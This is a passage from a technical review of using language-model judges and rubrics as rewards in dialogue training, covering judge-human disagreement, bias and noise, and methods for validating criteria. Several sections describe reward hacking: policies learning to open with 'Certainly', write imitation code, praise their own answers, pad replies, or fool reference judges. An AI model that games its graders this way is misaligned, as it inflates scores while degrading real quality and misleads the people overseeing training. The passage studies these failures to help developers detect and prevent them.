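*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) tested how models interpret questions whose meaning depends on context. In one item, an older sibling asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but models chose "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." On 400 hard items with five options each, the best model was right 67% of the time and people 88%. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and people disagreed on them, so the gap is probably smaller in ordinary dialogue. They found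 that models often picked meanings that people considered too strong or unsupported by the context.

GPT-4o had written the contexts to convey particular meanings. On the hard items, at least four of five annotators agreed with each other, but their consensus matched the intended meaning only 27% of the time. A judge may therefore find a purpose in a model's reply that human readers consistently miss.

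Models can also become more confident in an interpretation without learning anything new. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, asked eight models to explain ambiguous social behavior, then repeated the question without adding any facts. The models expressed more certainty at the end of the dialogue than when asked the final question directly. This suggests that a judge's confidence about a speaker's purpose is weak evidence of that purpose, though the study didn't test judges.

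Peng and colleagues found that even when criteria are explicit, judges often treat partial evidence as fully meeting a criterion or add requirements it doesn't contain. When scoring intentionality, a judge might give full credit to any reply that mentions pets, or mark down a good distraction because it doesn't mention them.

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, used models for two kinds of judgment. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled users' messages as collaborative or directive, and its agreement with annotators was fair, while the annotators' agreement with each other was moderate. GPT-5 scored the quality of finished work, and its scores correlated with human scores about as well as human scores correlated with each other. The tasks used different models, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the pattern that purpose is harder to judge than product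 quality.

### Different use of the scale

Sunkavalli's 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a scale of 1,000, from 30 above the human average (Llama 3.3 70B) to 189 below it (Claude Sonnet 4.6). A constant difference can change which responses reach a fixed pass mark, but it has no effect on GRPO.

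A judge that avoids part of the scale can give equal scores to replies that people rate differently. Suppose people rate three replies 3, 4 and 5 for style. A harsh judge that almost never awards a 4 may give them 2, 3 and 3, and then the policy can't learn what made the third reply better than the second.

Some judges avoid the top of the scale. In a collection of essays by English learners that Rao and Callison-Burch used, human raters put 36.3% of their ratings in the top two of five levels, while none of the five scoring methods in the main analysis put more than 4.2% there. Judges also scored below the human raters on three of the four dialogue collections, though by less. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, but they call this exploratory. In two of four English essay sets, Sunkavalli found that judges were too generous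 to weak essays and too harsh on strong ones. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. A correction that works for one kind of material may therefore fail on another.

### A metric that people score alike and judges don't

High agreement among people doesn't guarantee that a judge will agree with them. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three trained annotators, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 scored 242 customer-service conversations using the same definitions. The table shows five metrics for the 122 telecom conversations, with human scores from one annotator. The last column shows how far apart the three annotators' averages were, relative to their mean, across both the telecom and retail conversations.

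| Metric | Human | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 | Spread among annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions taken only after confirmation | 0.993 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.15 |
| Confirmations requested when safety required them | 0.860 | 0.187 | 0.204 | 0.20 |
| Turn efficiency | 0.875 | 0.963 | 0.985 | 0.14 |
| Necessary clarifications requested | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.995 | 0.15 |
| Goal achieved after a speech-recognition error | 0.051 | 0.270 | 0.317 | 0.77 |

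The judges came close to the human score for turn efficiency but gave about a fifth of the human score for confirming irreversible actions, even though the annotators were about equally consistent on the two metrics. All three annotators scored both safety metrics far higher than the judges did, so the gap doesn't depend on which annotator is used as the standard. The gap was much smaller in the retail conversations.

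Singh and colleagues trace the gap to cases where the agent hands the customer over to a person. A handover can be the safe choice or a failure to finish the job, and the definitions don't make clear which. The researchers also describe the human annotators as stricter about safety. But under their definitions a high score means the agent behaved safely, and the annotators gave higher scores than the judges, so the judges were stricter.

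The study compares averages over groups of about 40 conversations, which can match even if the individual scores don't. It can't show how well the annotators agreed on single conversations, or whether the judges' error was the same for each one. A constant error seems unlikely, because an action either had confirmation or didn't, and people passed nearly all of them. A judge that passes only a fifth of them is making distinctions that people don't make, and a policy trained on its scores would learn from those distinctions.

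### Why agreement between judges doesn't validate a criterion

Checking one judge against another, as Gandhi and colleagues did with Qwen and Claude, doesn't fully make up for a shortage of human ratings, because both judges may differ from people in the same way.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) documents such a case in law. Three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam, using the same official rules and model answers. Agreement within each group, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three leading models the researchers studied most closely (Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). On two of the three exam questions, both groups reached 0.75. On the other question, alpha was −0.34 for the examiners and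 0.68 for the three models.

The grading rules didn't cover an answer that reaches the right conclusion but omits the decisive section of the law. Three answers to one question did this. One examiner gave them 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them 6 to 8. The three leading models gave 5.5 to 7. Akarajaradwong and colleagues classed 22 of the 26 models with the majority, and no model reproduced the stricter examiner's reading. The models agreed because they resolved the ambiguity the same way, even though the rules were still ambiguous.

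Even "majority" slightly overstates the result, because the count included any model whose scores on the three answers averaged at least 5. The leading models gave one of these answers 5.5 or 6, the range for "acceptable" reasoning, while the examiners had called its reasoning either "unusable" or "good". The sample is also small, and the 95% range for the difference between the two alphas is 0.03 to 0.76.

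The same could happen with the strict and lenient readings of intentionality. If every judge used the lenient reading, their scores would agree closely with each other even if half or all of the human raters used the strict one.

Rao and Callison-Burch compared three language models and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning, on two established sets of human-rated chatbot conversations, FED and USR. The figures are quadratic-weighted kappas.

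| Collection | Between judges | Judges and human labels | One rater and the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| FED, single turns | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FED, whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| USR, Topical-Chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| USR, PersonaChat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

The judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels in every collection. Label noise alone could produce this pattern, and the judges matched the labels about as well as a single rater matched the others. But Rao and Callison-Burch found that on 84 of Jev's most confident errors, including some from collections outside dialogue, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. However, the raters disagreed on most of these items, so some of the answers were wrong only because the labels were averaged.

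Judges' errors overlap less on explicit checks. Peng and colleagues found that three leading models shared only 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If these figures are shared errors as a percentage of all errors, the errors still have some common cause, because independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would share about 5%.

Low agreement between judges can mean that a criterion is underspecified. This may be why the judges in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) agreed poorly on cultural sensitivity but fairly well on whether a reply refused a request. High agreement shows only that the judges apply a criterion in the same way, and it doesn't validate the criterion because people may apply it differently.

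### Whether stronger judges close the gap

Judges largely agree with human raters on explicit criteria. In the benchmark by Peng and colleagues, GPT-OSS-20B scored 85.6% on research reports and 72.3% on coding logs. The best judges reached 94.7% and 89.4%, about the same as the human annotators' averages of 94.5% and 90.5% against the final labels.

Progress on implied meaning is less steady. GPT-5 got 62% of the hard items in *DRInQ* right, the same as the older GPT-4o, while GPT-5-Nano got 45%. In the voice-agent study, GPT-5 was no closer than GPT-4.1 to the human score for confirming irreversible actions. A newer version may also give lower scores without ranking any better. Sunkavalli found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored essays 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5, but its correlation with human scores was almost the same (0.53, compared with 0.51).

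Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their tests with more reasoning effort and with each company's more expensive model. In every collection that used graded scales, judges still agreed with each other more than with people, and the more expensive models repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors. Two of those three models were older than the cheaper ones they replaced, so the comparison didn't isolate the effect of capability.

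When the instructions allow two readings, a more capable judge is not necessarily more likely to choose the one the panel uses. Eight of the models in the Thai study had also taken the exam, and the one with the lowest exam score sided most strongly with the majority as a judge. Eight models are too few to establish a trend, but their results give no sign that models better at law would have found the minority reading. Larger judges likewise came closer to SummEval's experts but not to its crowdworkers.

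For intentionality, a stronger judge should therefore help most once the definition specifies which purposes count. Style may be more promising, since a judge has outperformed people at identifying the real speaker. That result also bears on how to replace the style criterion. Neither Gandhi and colleagues' 50 samples nor these studies show how much of Claude's gap on the two criteria a stronger judge would close.

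## What training does to an imperfect criterion

Claude's correlation of 0.34 on intentionality doesn't show what would happen if a developer trained on the criterion, because it lumps together errors that affect training very differently. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate these errors by writing the judge's score as a sum:

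judge score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is the amount a judge adds to or subtracts from a score because of a feature of the reply unrelated to quality, such as flattery or extra length. Noise is error that isn't tied to any feature. A policy can learn to exploit bias, for example by writing longer replies, but it can't learn to exploit noise because no feature of the reply predicts it. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the average bias of the policy's scores while its average true quality stays flat or falls.

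Noise in this sense can be the same from one scoring to the next. A judge may misread an odd phrase the same way every time, but if the phrase almost never comes up, the policy has no chance to exploit the mistake. The mistake becomes a bias when it is triggered by something the policy can repeat.

### Noise slows learning

Suppose a judge marks replies pass or fail, and at random it passes 20% of the bad ones and fails 30% of the good ones. Good replies then pass 70% of the time and bad replies 20%. The average difference in reward is 0.5 instead of 1, so training still favors good replies, but half as strongly. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards, give the general form of this factor:

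J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

In theory, the policy learns more slowly when J is between 0 and 1, learns nothing when J is 0, and gets worse when J is negative. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, adds another factor.

Graded scores behave similarly. If a judge's scores correlate with true quality at r within a large group, a reply one standard deviation better than the group's mean gets an average advantage of r. At r = 0.34, that is about a third of the advantage a perfect judge would give. The rest of each reply's advantage is random error, which averages out over many replies. Detecting a given difference in quality takes about 1/r² times as many replies as with a perfect judge, which is nearly nine times as many at r = 0.34 and four times as many at r = 0.5.

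Most experiments show that policies can learn from very noisy rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of a model's mathematics questions, its test accuracy still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. But another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed when they reversed only 30%. Noise can also lower the final result when training has a fixed length or a penalty for moving away from the starting model, because noise slows learning and the policy may never catch up.

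Noise does more harm when the replies in a group are about equally good, because GRPO then magnifies it by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing this division improved results when rewards were noisy and finely graded.

### Bias gives the policy something to learn

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and systematic checker errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where every answer could be checked exactly. Random errors delayed learning but usually had little effect on the model's final performance. The researchers then made the checker pass any answer that contained a chosen word, and the outcome depended on which word they chose.

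When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and then usually did the sum correctly. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy leveled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation program code with an invented output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%.

Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to the quality of the answers that contain the rewarded phrase. Before training, they measured how common a phrase was and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. Rewarding a common phrase led to collapse if it appeared in bad answers and to a plateau if it appeared in good ones. Rare phrases that appeared in bad answers tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them.

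The checker's initial error rate poorly predicted the damage. In another test, the checker passed wrong answers that were close to the right one. When it passed both those that were too high and those that were too low, the model plateaued. When it passed only those that were too high, or only those that were too low, it accepted fewer wrong answers but did more damage, probably because it pushed the model consistently in one direction.

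Using the correct checker on one training step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct work. To apply this remedy in dialogue, a developer would need people to rate replies throughout training.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with judges and rubrics. They trained Qwen3-4B to follow instructions or answer health questions, and added a bonus of 0.5 to the reward whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They placed the start of hacking at the step where the bonus had visibly inflated the average reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring replies.

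| Feature that earned the bonus | Start of hacking, instructions | Start of hacking, health |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Friendly or reassuring phrases | Never | Step 68 |
| A fixed format | Step 301 | Never |
| Praise of its own answer | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The policy learned to use a feature sooner if good replies already tended to contain it. In the first 60 steps, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in successful replies as in unsuccessful ones, and self-praise took longest to spread. Friendly phrases in health answers spread first, and they were about equally common in successful and unsuccessful replies. This pattern comes from only six runs, but it suggests that a judge's bias toward warmth is one of the easier biases to exploit in dialogue, where many good replies are already warm.

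Hacking began earlier when the bonus was larger. For particular words in health answers, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.0. Once hacking began, the rewarded feature usually spread to at least another 40% of replies within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed format, which the untrained model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked.

Hacking also reduced the models' actual ability. On HealthBench, a set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians, Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus. The bonus for friendly phrases erased nearly all of that gain (43.2), and the bonus for self-praise left the model worse than before training (36.1).

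In this experiment, "true quality" meant the first judge's score without the bonus, so it also came from a model. Two of the researchers checked replies from 24 training steps and differed from that judge by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is small, but an average doesn't show whether the judge ranked the replies correctly.

### Why the correlation can't forecast the result

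Selection shows how useful a weak judge can seem. Suppose a policy writes 16 replies and a developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. If the scores and true quality are jointly normal, a reply's expected quality is r times its score, with both measured in standard deviations from the mean. The highest of 16 normal scores averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain in true quality is:

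1.77 × r

That is 0.60 standard deviations at r = 0.34 and 0.88 at r = 0.5. Under these assumptions, a judge captures a fraction r of the possible gain. Landesberg's judge came fairly close, capturing 21% with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

Training changes the policy's replies, so this formula can fail when r was measured on earlier ones. If it held throughout training, even a poor judge would keep improving the policy. Suppose a judge's score is true quality plus noise, and the score correlates with true quality at 0.5. Suppose also that padding a reply lowers its true quality by one standard deviation, but the judge adds a bonus of two standard deviations for it. A padded reply then scores one standard deviation higher on average than an unpadded one, although it is worse.

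| Share of replies that are padded | Correlation of judge's score with true quality | Change in average true quality | Change in average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.49 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 50% | 0.33 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| 100% | 0.50 | −1.00 | +1.00 |

When only 1% of replies are padded, the correlation is almost the same as it would be without the bias, and a sample of 50 might not include a single padded reply. GRPO still rewards padding whenever it appears. Once every reply is padded, the correlation is back to 0.50, because padding no longer distinguishes one reply from another. Measuring the correlation again after training could therefore miss the damage. People would notice it if they compared the new replies with the old ones, or with real ones, as Gandhi and colleagues had people do.

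A judge's errors can also change because the policy becomes more persuasive. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that, without access to the right answers, rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% from strong ones. That comparison used separate models, and the survey found few direct measurements of the same effect during training.

### A weak criterion in a sum

A weak criterion can also outweigh a better one. Suppose a reward adds a style score and a content score that are uncorrelated within a group, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1. Their variances are 0.04 and 0.01, so style accounts for 80% of the reward's variance. The formula that Ichihara and colleagues derived gives a correlation with the advantage of 0.89 for style and 0.45 for content.

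Now suppose the judge's style scores correlate with human style ratings at 0.35, and its content scores with human content ratings at 0.5. If each score is unrelated to people's ratings of the other quality, the reward's correlation with each human rating is the product of two correlations:

| Reward | Correlation with human content ratings | Correlation with human style ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Content alone | 0.50 | 0 |
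| Content plus style | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Content plus style, each standardized first | 0.35 | 0.25 |

Adding the style score to the reward cuts its agreement with human raters about content by more than half. About 70% of the variance in the combined reward comes from differences in the style score that human style ratings don't explain.

More extreme imbalances are easy to produce. In a worked example in *CorrGRPO* (2026), one of three rewards accounts for about 91% of the total variance and covariance because its scale is larger. Ichihara and colleagues fix this by standardizing each criterion's scores within the group before adding them. Two uncorrelated criteria then each have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. But the weak style score still considerably reduces agreement on content, as the last row of the table shows. Standardizing also gives full influence to a criterion whose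 scores barely differ within a group, even if those differences are mostly noise.

Leaving out style can therefore make sense even if its scores contain some information. The decision depends on how much the developer values style and how much agreement about content they would give up for it.

### Weak and strong judges in medicine and science

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the quality of the judge matters by training the same policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). The policy answered medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same answers but was not used in training.

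Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria the training judge had newly begun to credit and calculated what share of them, weighted by importance, all three panel models rejected.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement with the model panel before training | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
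| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

This was hard to predict from the weak judge's initial error rate. Before training, the judge gave credit that the panel's majority rejected in only about 10% of its medical judgments. But the panel already rejected 39% of the new medical credits at the first measurement, because these were concentrated where the policy was changing. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rejected share also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

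On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. The weak judge therefore led to a smaller improvement, but its policy still ended above its starting score, whereas the dialogue models ended up worse than they started.

The panel is a reasonable reference but not a substitute for people. On a separate set of about 3,200 expert judgments per subject, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 for agreement with human experts (macro-F1, which weights passes and fails equally). GPT-OSS-120B scored in the same range, at 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. So when the panel rejected a credit that GPT-OSS-120B had given, human experts might have agreed with either. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5, but the gap was smaller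 than its disagreement with the panel suggests. The experts also rated answers by older GPT-4 models, not by the trained policies, whose answers were the ones that might have exploited a judge's errors.

### How judges gave undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 rejected credits into three types. Suppose, in the lost cat example, that a criterion requires a reply to express hope that the cat returns and ask about getting another pet. The three mistakes would look like this:

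- The judge accepts part of a requirement (36.0% of cases). It passes "I hope she comes back", which never asks about another pet.
- The judge treats something implied as if the reply had stated it (34.6%). It passes "I hope she comes back. The house must feel empty without a pet", reading the second sentence as the missing question.
- The judge accepts something on the same topic (29.4%). It passes "I hope she comes back. How old is she?" because the question is about a pet.

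The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was similar for both and hardly changed during training. The classification is approximate because GPT-5.4 described the cause of each mistake and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into types. Judges scoring intentionality seem especially likely to make the mistake about implied content, because speakers usually don't state their purposes.

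### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Asking three expensive models to check every answer is costly, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They showed the policy the rubric, sampled ten answers to each question, and then measured how probable the same policy found those answers with and without the rubric:

gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

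The gap is normally negative, and it moves toward zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it. Across the four training runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap leveled off or reversed partway through training, while the training reward kept rising until about the end. The gap always peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, so stopping at the gap's peak would have avoided most of the decline in that score.

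This works because seeing the rubric helped the policy so much. Before training, the policy's medical answers scored 0.75 with the panel when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. A dialogue criterion scored against a reference response would presumably need that response in the prompt, and the policy might just copy it. The signal also can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because the gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric, whether the rubric is good or bad.

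### A good judge with an incomplete rubric

The strong judge didn't prevent a second kind of failure. In its medical run, the three panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric. When they judged quality without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Their ratings without the rubric, from 1 to 7, show what changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
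|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 during training and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues present the link between the rubrics and these changes as a correlation, since they didn't train on a rubric with more penalties.

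The comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral either, because the researchers told the judges to rate conciseness, count false claims and mark down long lists with several errors. These instructions targeted the faults the trained policy had developed. Judges with looser instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often. Still, the overall rating fell less when the training judge was stronger. It fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science under the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 under the strong one.

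The information completeness criterion in the dialogue reward had the same gap. A style criterion could have filled it, since the real speakers don't talk in long, excessively polite monologues. Gandhi and colleagues may therefore have dropped the criterion best suited to catching the monologues their policies went on to produce. It would have helped only if the judge gave such replies low style scores, which is doubtful because its style scores correlated poorly with human ratings.

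### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then raises the reward only on steps that use that criterion.

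Suppose two answers both have an advantage of 4 before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The first gets all 4 points from one criterion, and the second gets 1 point from each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, both answers average 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. The answer that is good in several ways therefore has a steadier reward. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation of their results.

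They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, to measure quality on separate questions. The table shows the average scores Claude gave the models late in training, from step 400 to 600.

| Model and subject | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
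| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline more than it improved the best result. For the 8B model in medicine, Claude's score peaked at 31.2 without dropout and 31.5 with half the criteria dropped. In science, the peaks were 67.5 and 69.8, and the score then fell by 21.5 points without dropout and 16.4 with it. A developer who could recognize the peak and stop training there would get most of the benefit without dropout. With 60% of the criteria dropped, the medical score late in training was slightly worse than without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

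Giving more weight to the criteria whose verdicts varied most within a group also lowered the medical score late in training, to 27.0 from 28.2 with ordinary training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the extra weight went to criteria the policy was already learning to exploit.

Random dropout works less well when several criteria in a rubric require the same thing. If three criteria share a requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement is removed entirely only 12.5% of the time. The researchers therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. They report that this improved Claude's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout in all six combinations of model size and subject.

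Most of these figures come from single training runs, and the one repeated setting calls for caution. When the researchers trained the 4B medical model a second time with half the criteria dropped, it scored 23.1 instead of 26.2, which erased its advantage over no dropout. The 2.8-point gain from dropping groups comes from the later runs, whereas ordinary dropout was ahead by 1.1 points in the earlier ones. The 8B model's gains in science are more convincing because they are more than twice as large as the difference between the repeated runs.

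Claude's scores are not human ratings either. Yang and colleagues argue that a constant bias in Claude couldn't make its scores fall while the training judge's rose. That is correct, but a bias that grows as the answers change could have this effect. Claude's scores could also rise without the answers getting better. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained by reasoning judges learned to write answers that also fooled the stronger reference judge.

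Rubric dropout would be hard to apply to Gandhi and colleagues' dialogue reward, which has only two criteria. The rubrics used to train with dropout averaged 27 to 30 criteria, and the method always kept at least three. Dropping one of two would leave the other as the entire reward. If the judge favors long replies on both criteria, padding would raise the reward whichever one remained.

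## How to validate a criterion before training on it

A criterion can fail as a reward in several ways, and no single measurement detects them all. People may disagree about what it means, or the judge may score it differently than people do. The judge may also agree with people on ordinary replies but favor bad replies that the policy writes only later in training. Developers can run the quickest tests first, which lets them drop an unworkable criterion after a few hours of rating instead of a full training run. Separate studies support the individual steps, but none tested the whole sequence on a dialogue reward.

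### Step 1: Write a definition with scored examples

The criterion's definition should settle the choices that raters would otherwise make themselves. For intentionality, it has to specify whether a reply must pursue the real speaker's purpose or just one the speaker could plausibly have had. For stylistic alignment, it has to list the features that count (length, formality, directness, tone) and explain how to score a reply that matches only some of them. For both criteria, it should also specify how much of the conversation the raters and the judge read.

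Scored examples show where a criterion's boundaries lie. The most useful ones separate the criterion from something people easily confuse with it. For example, the real reply might be "Nope. Ask Dave." in a conversation where the earlier turns show that the speaker is always curt.

| Generated reply | Style score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "No idea. Try Sam." | 5 | Equally short and blunt; the different name doesn't matter |
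| "I'm afraid I don't know." | 3 | Short, but more formal |
| "I'm so sorry, I don't know, but Dave may be able to help you." | 1 | Same content, but long and apologetic |

The highest-scoring reply has different content and the lowest-scoring reply has the same content, so a rater can see that content isn't part of the criterion.

Examples can also improve a judge's ratings, but not always. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) added four rated examples to the prompts of several judges. GPT-4o-mini's correlation with human ratings of the SummEval summaries rose from 0.49 to 0.60, probably because the examples led it to use the scale more like the raters did. But when GPT-4o rated the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, the examples lowered its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.55. Developers therefore have to test the examples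 along with the rest of the prompt.

If the writers of a definition can't agree on one reply that clearly deserves a 5 and another that clearly deserves a 1, the definition isn't ready for raters.

### Step 2: Have at least three people rate the same replies

Developers should choose the panel deliberately and describe it in their results, since two reliable panels can apply the same instructions differently, as SummEval's experts and crowdworkers did. Three raters is a practical minimum. When only two raters disagree, developers can't tell from the scores which one is unusual. A third rater also lets them compare each rater with the average of the others.

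Raters should work alone, see the replies in random order, and not know which model wrote them or how the judge scored them. In a pilot for *Enjoy Your Talk* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn dialogue, five annotators scored 59 turns with the judge's scores on their screens. For three of the nine dialogue models, the judge's empathy scores correlated with the annotators' average at 0.96 to 0.99. These correlations may be so high partly because the annotators anchored on the judge's scores, a risk the researchers acknowledge. Each model had only six or seven scored turns on average, so some of the high correlations may also be due to chance.

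A pilot of about 50 replies is enough to reveal a badly confused definition. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) recommends comparing a judge with people only if the people agree with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at least 0.2. In the paper's simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed the test when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes passed when agreement was lower.

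Low agreement can have different causes, and the disputed replies usually show which one is at work. For intentionality, it helps to have each rater write down the purpose they saw in the real line:

- If the raters fall into two consistent groups, the definition allows two readings and the developer has to pick one.
- If their answers scatter, the conversation probably doesn't contain enough information to identify the purpose, and raters need more of it or the criterion needs to go.
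- If nearly all the replies are about equally good, the raters may be fine, and the developer should collect more varied replies.

After a change to the definition, the panel should rate new replies, because raters who have discussed the old ones will agree about them whether or not the new wording is clearer. If agreement is still low, the criterion can't be validated, because there is no human standard to compare the judge with.

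### Step 3: Compare the training judge with the panel

This comparison has to use the same judge that will score replies in training, with the same prompt, settings and input. Gandhi and colleagues report correlations with human ratings for Claude but used Qwen as the judge in training. Developers should also finish revising the prompt on one set of replies before measuring agreement on another. Otherwise, the measured agreement will partly reflect how they fitted the prompt to the first set.

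The policy learns from differences between replies to the same conversation, so the sample should include several replies to each one. For each criterion, the developer subtracts each scorer's average for a conversation from that scorer's ratings of the replies, then correlates the results across scorers. The confidence interval for the correlation should come from resampling whole conversations, since replies to the same conversation are not independent.

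The judge's correlation with the panel needs a baseline, and the simplest is how well each rater agrees with the others. If the raters are A, B and C, the developer correlates A's ratings with the average of B's and C's, then correlates the judge's scores with that same average, and repeats this for B and C. If the judge's average correlation is close to the held-out raters', the judge agrees with the panel about as well as another person would. Both correlations are measured against the same noisy averages, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the agreement ceiling.

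If agreement was good in step 2 but the result at this step is poor, the problem is probably the judge or its prompt. The developer can try a stronger judge without changing the criterion.

### How many replies to rate

Gandhi and colleagues kept criteria with correlations above 0.5 and dropped style at 0.35. A developer who wants to tell these two values apart can work out the sample size with the same transformation that gives the interval for 50 samples. If each criterion has its own sample of n replies, then:

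n = 3 + 2 · [(1.96 + 0.84) / (atanh 0.50 − atanh 0.35)]²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The transformed correlations are 0.549 and 0.365, a gap of 0.184, so n is about 470 replies per criterion, or 940 in all.

Rating both criteria on the same replies usually requires fewer replies than rating each on a separate sample. If the sample has unusually many easy or difficult replies to score, both correlations shift in the same direction, and this shared error cancels when you subtract one from the other. If s is the correlation between the sampling errors of the two estimates, the number of replies needed falls from 470 to roughly 470 × (1 − s).

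The value of s depends on how closely the two criteria are related. The table gives three invented cases, calculated with the standard large-sample formula for two correlations from the same items.

| Correlation between the two criteria, for people and for the judge | Correlation between one scorer's rating of one criterion and the other scorer's rating of the other | s | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
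| 0 | 0 | 0 | 470 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.34 | 310 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 190 |

Even in the top row, the developer needs half as many replies, because the same 470 can be used for both criteria. The bottom row requires fewer, but two criteria that correlate at 0.8 may be measuring one general impression. A pilot gives a rough value for s, and without one it is safer to plan for 470 replies.

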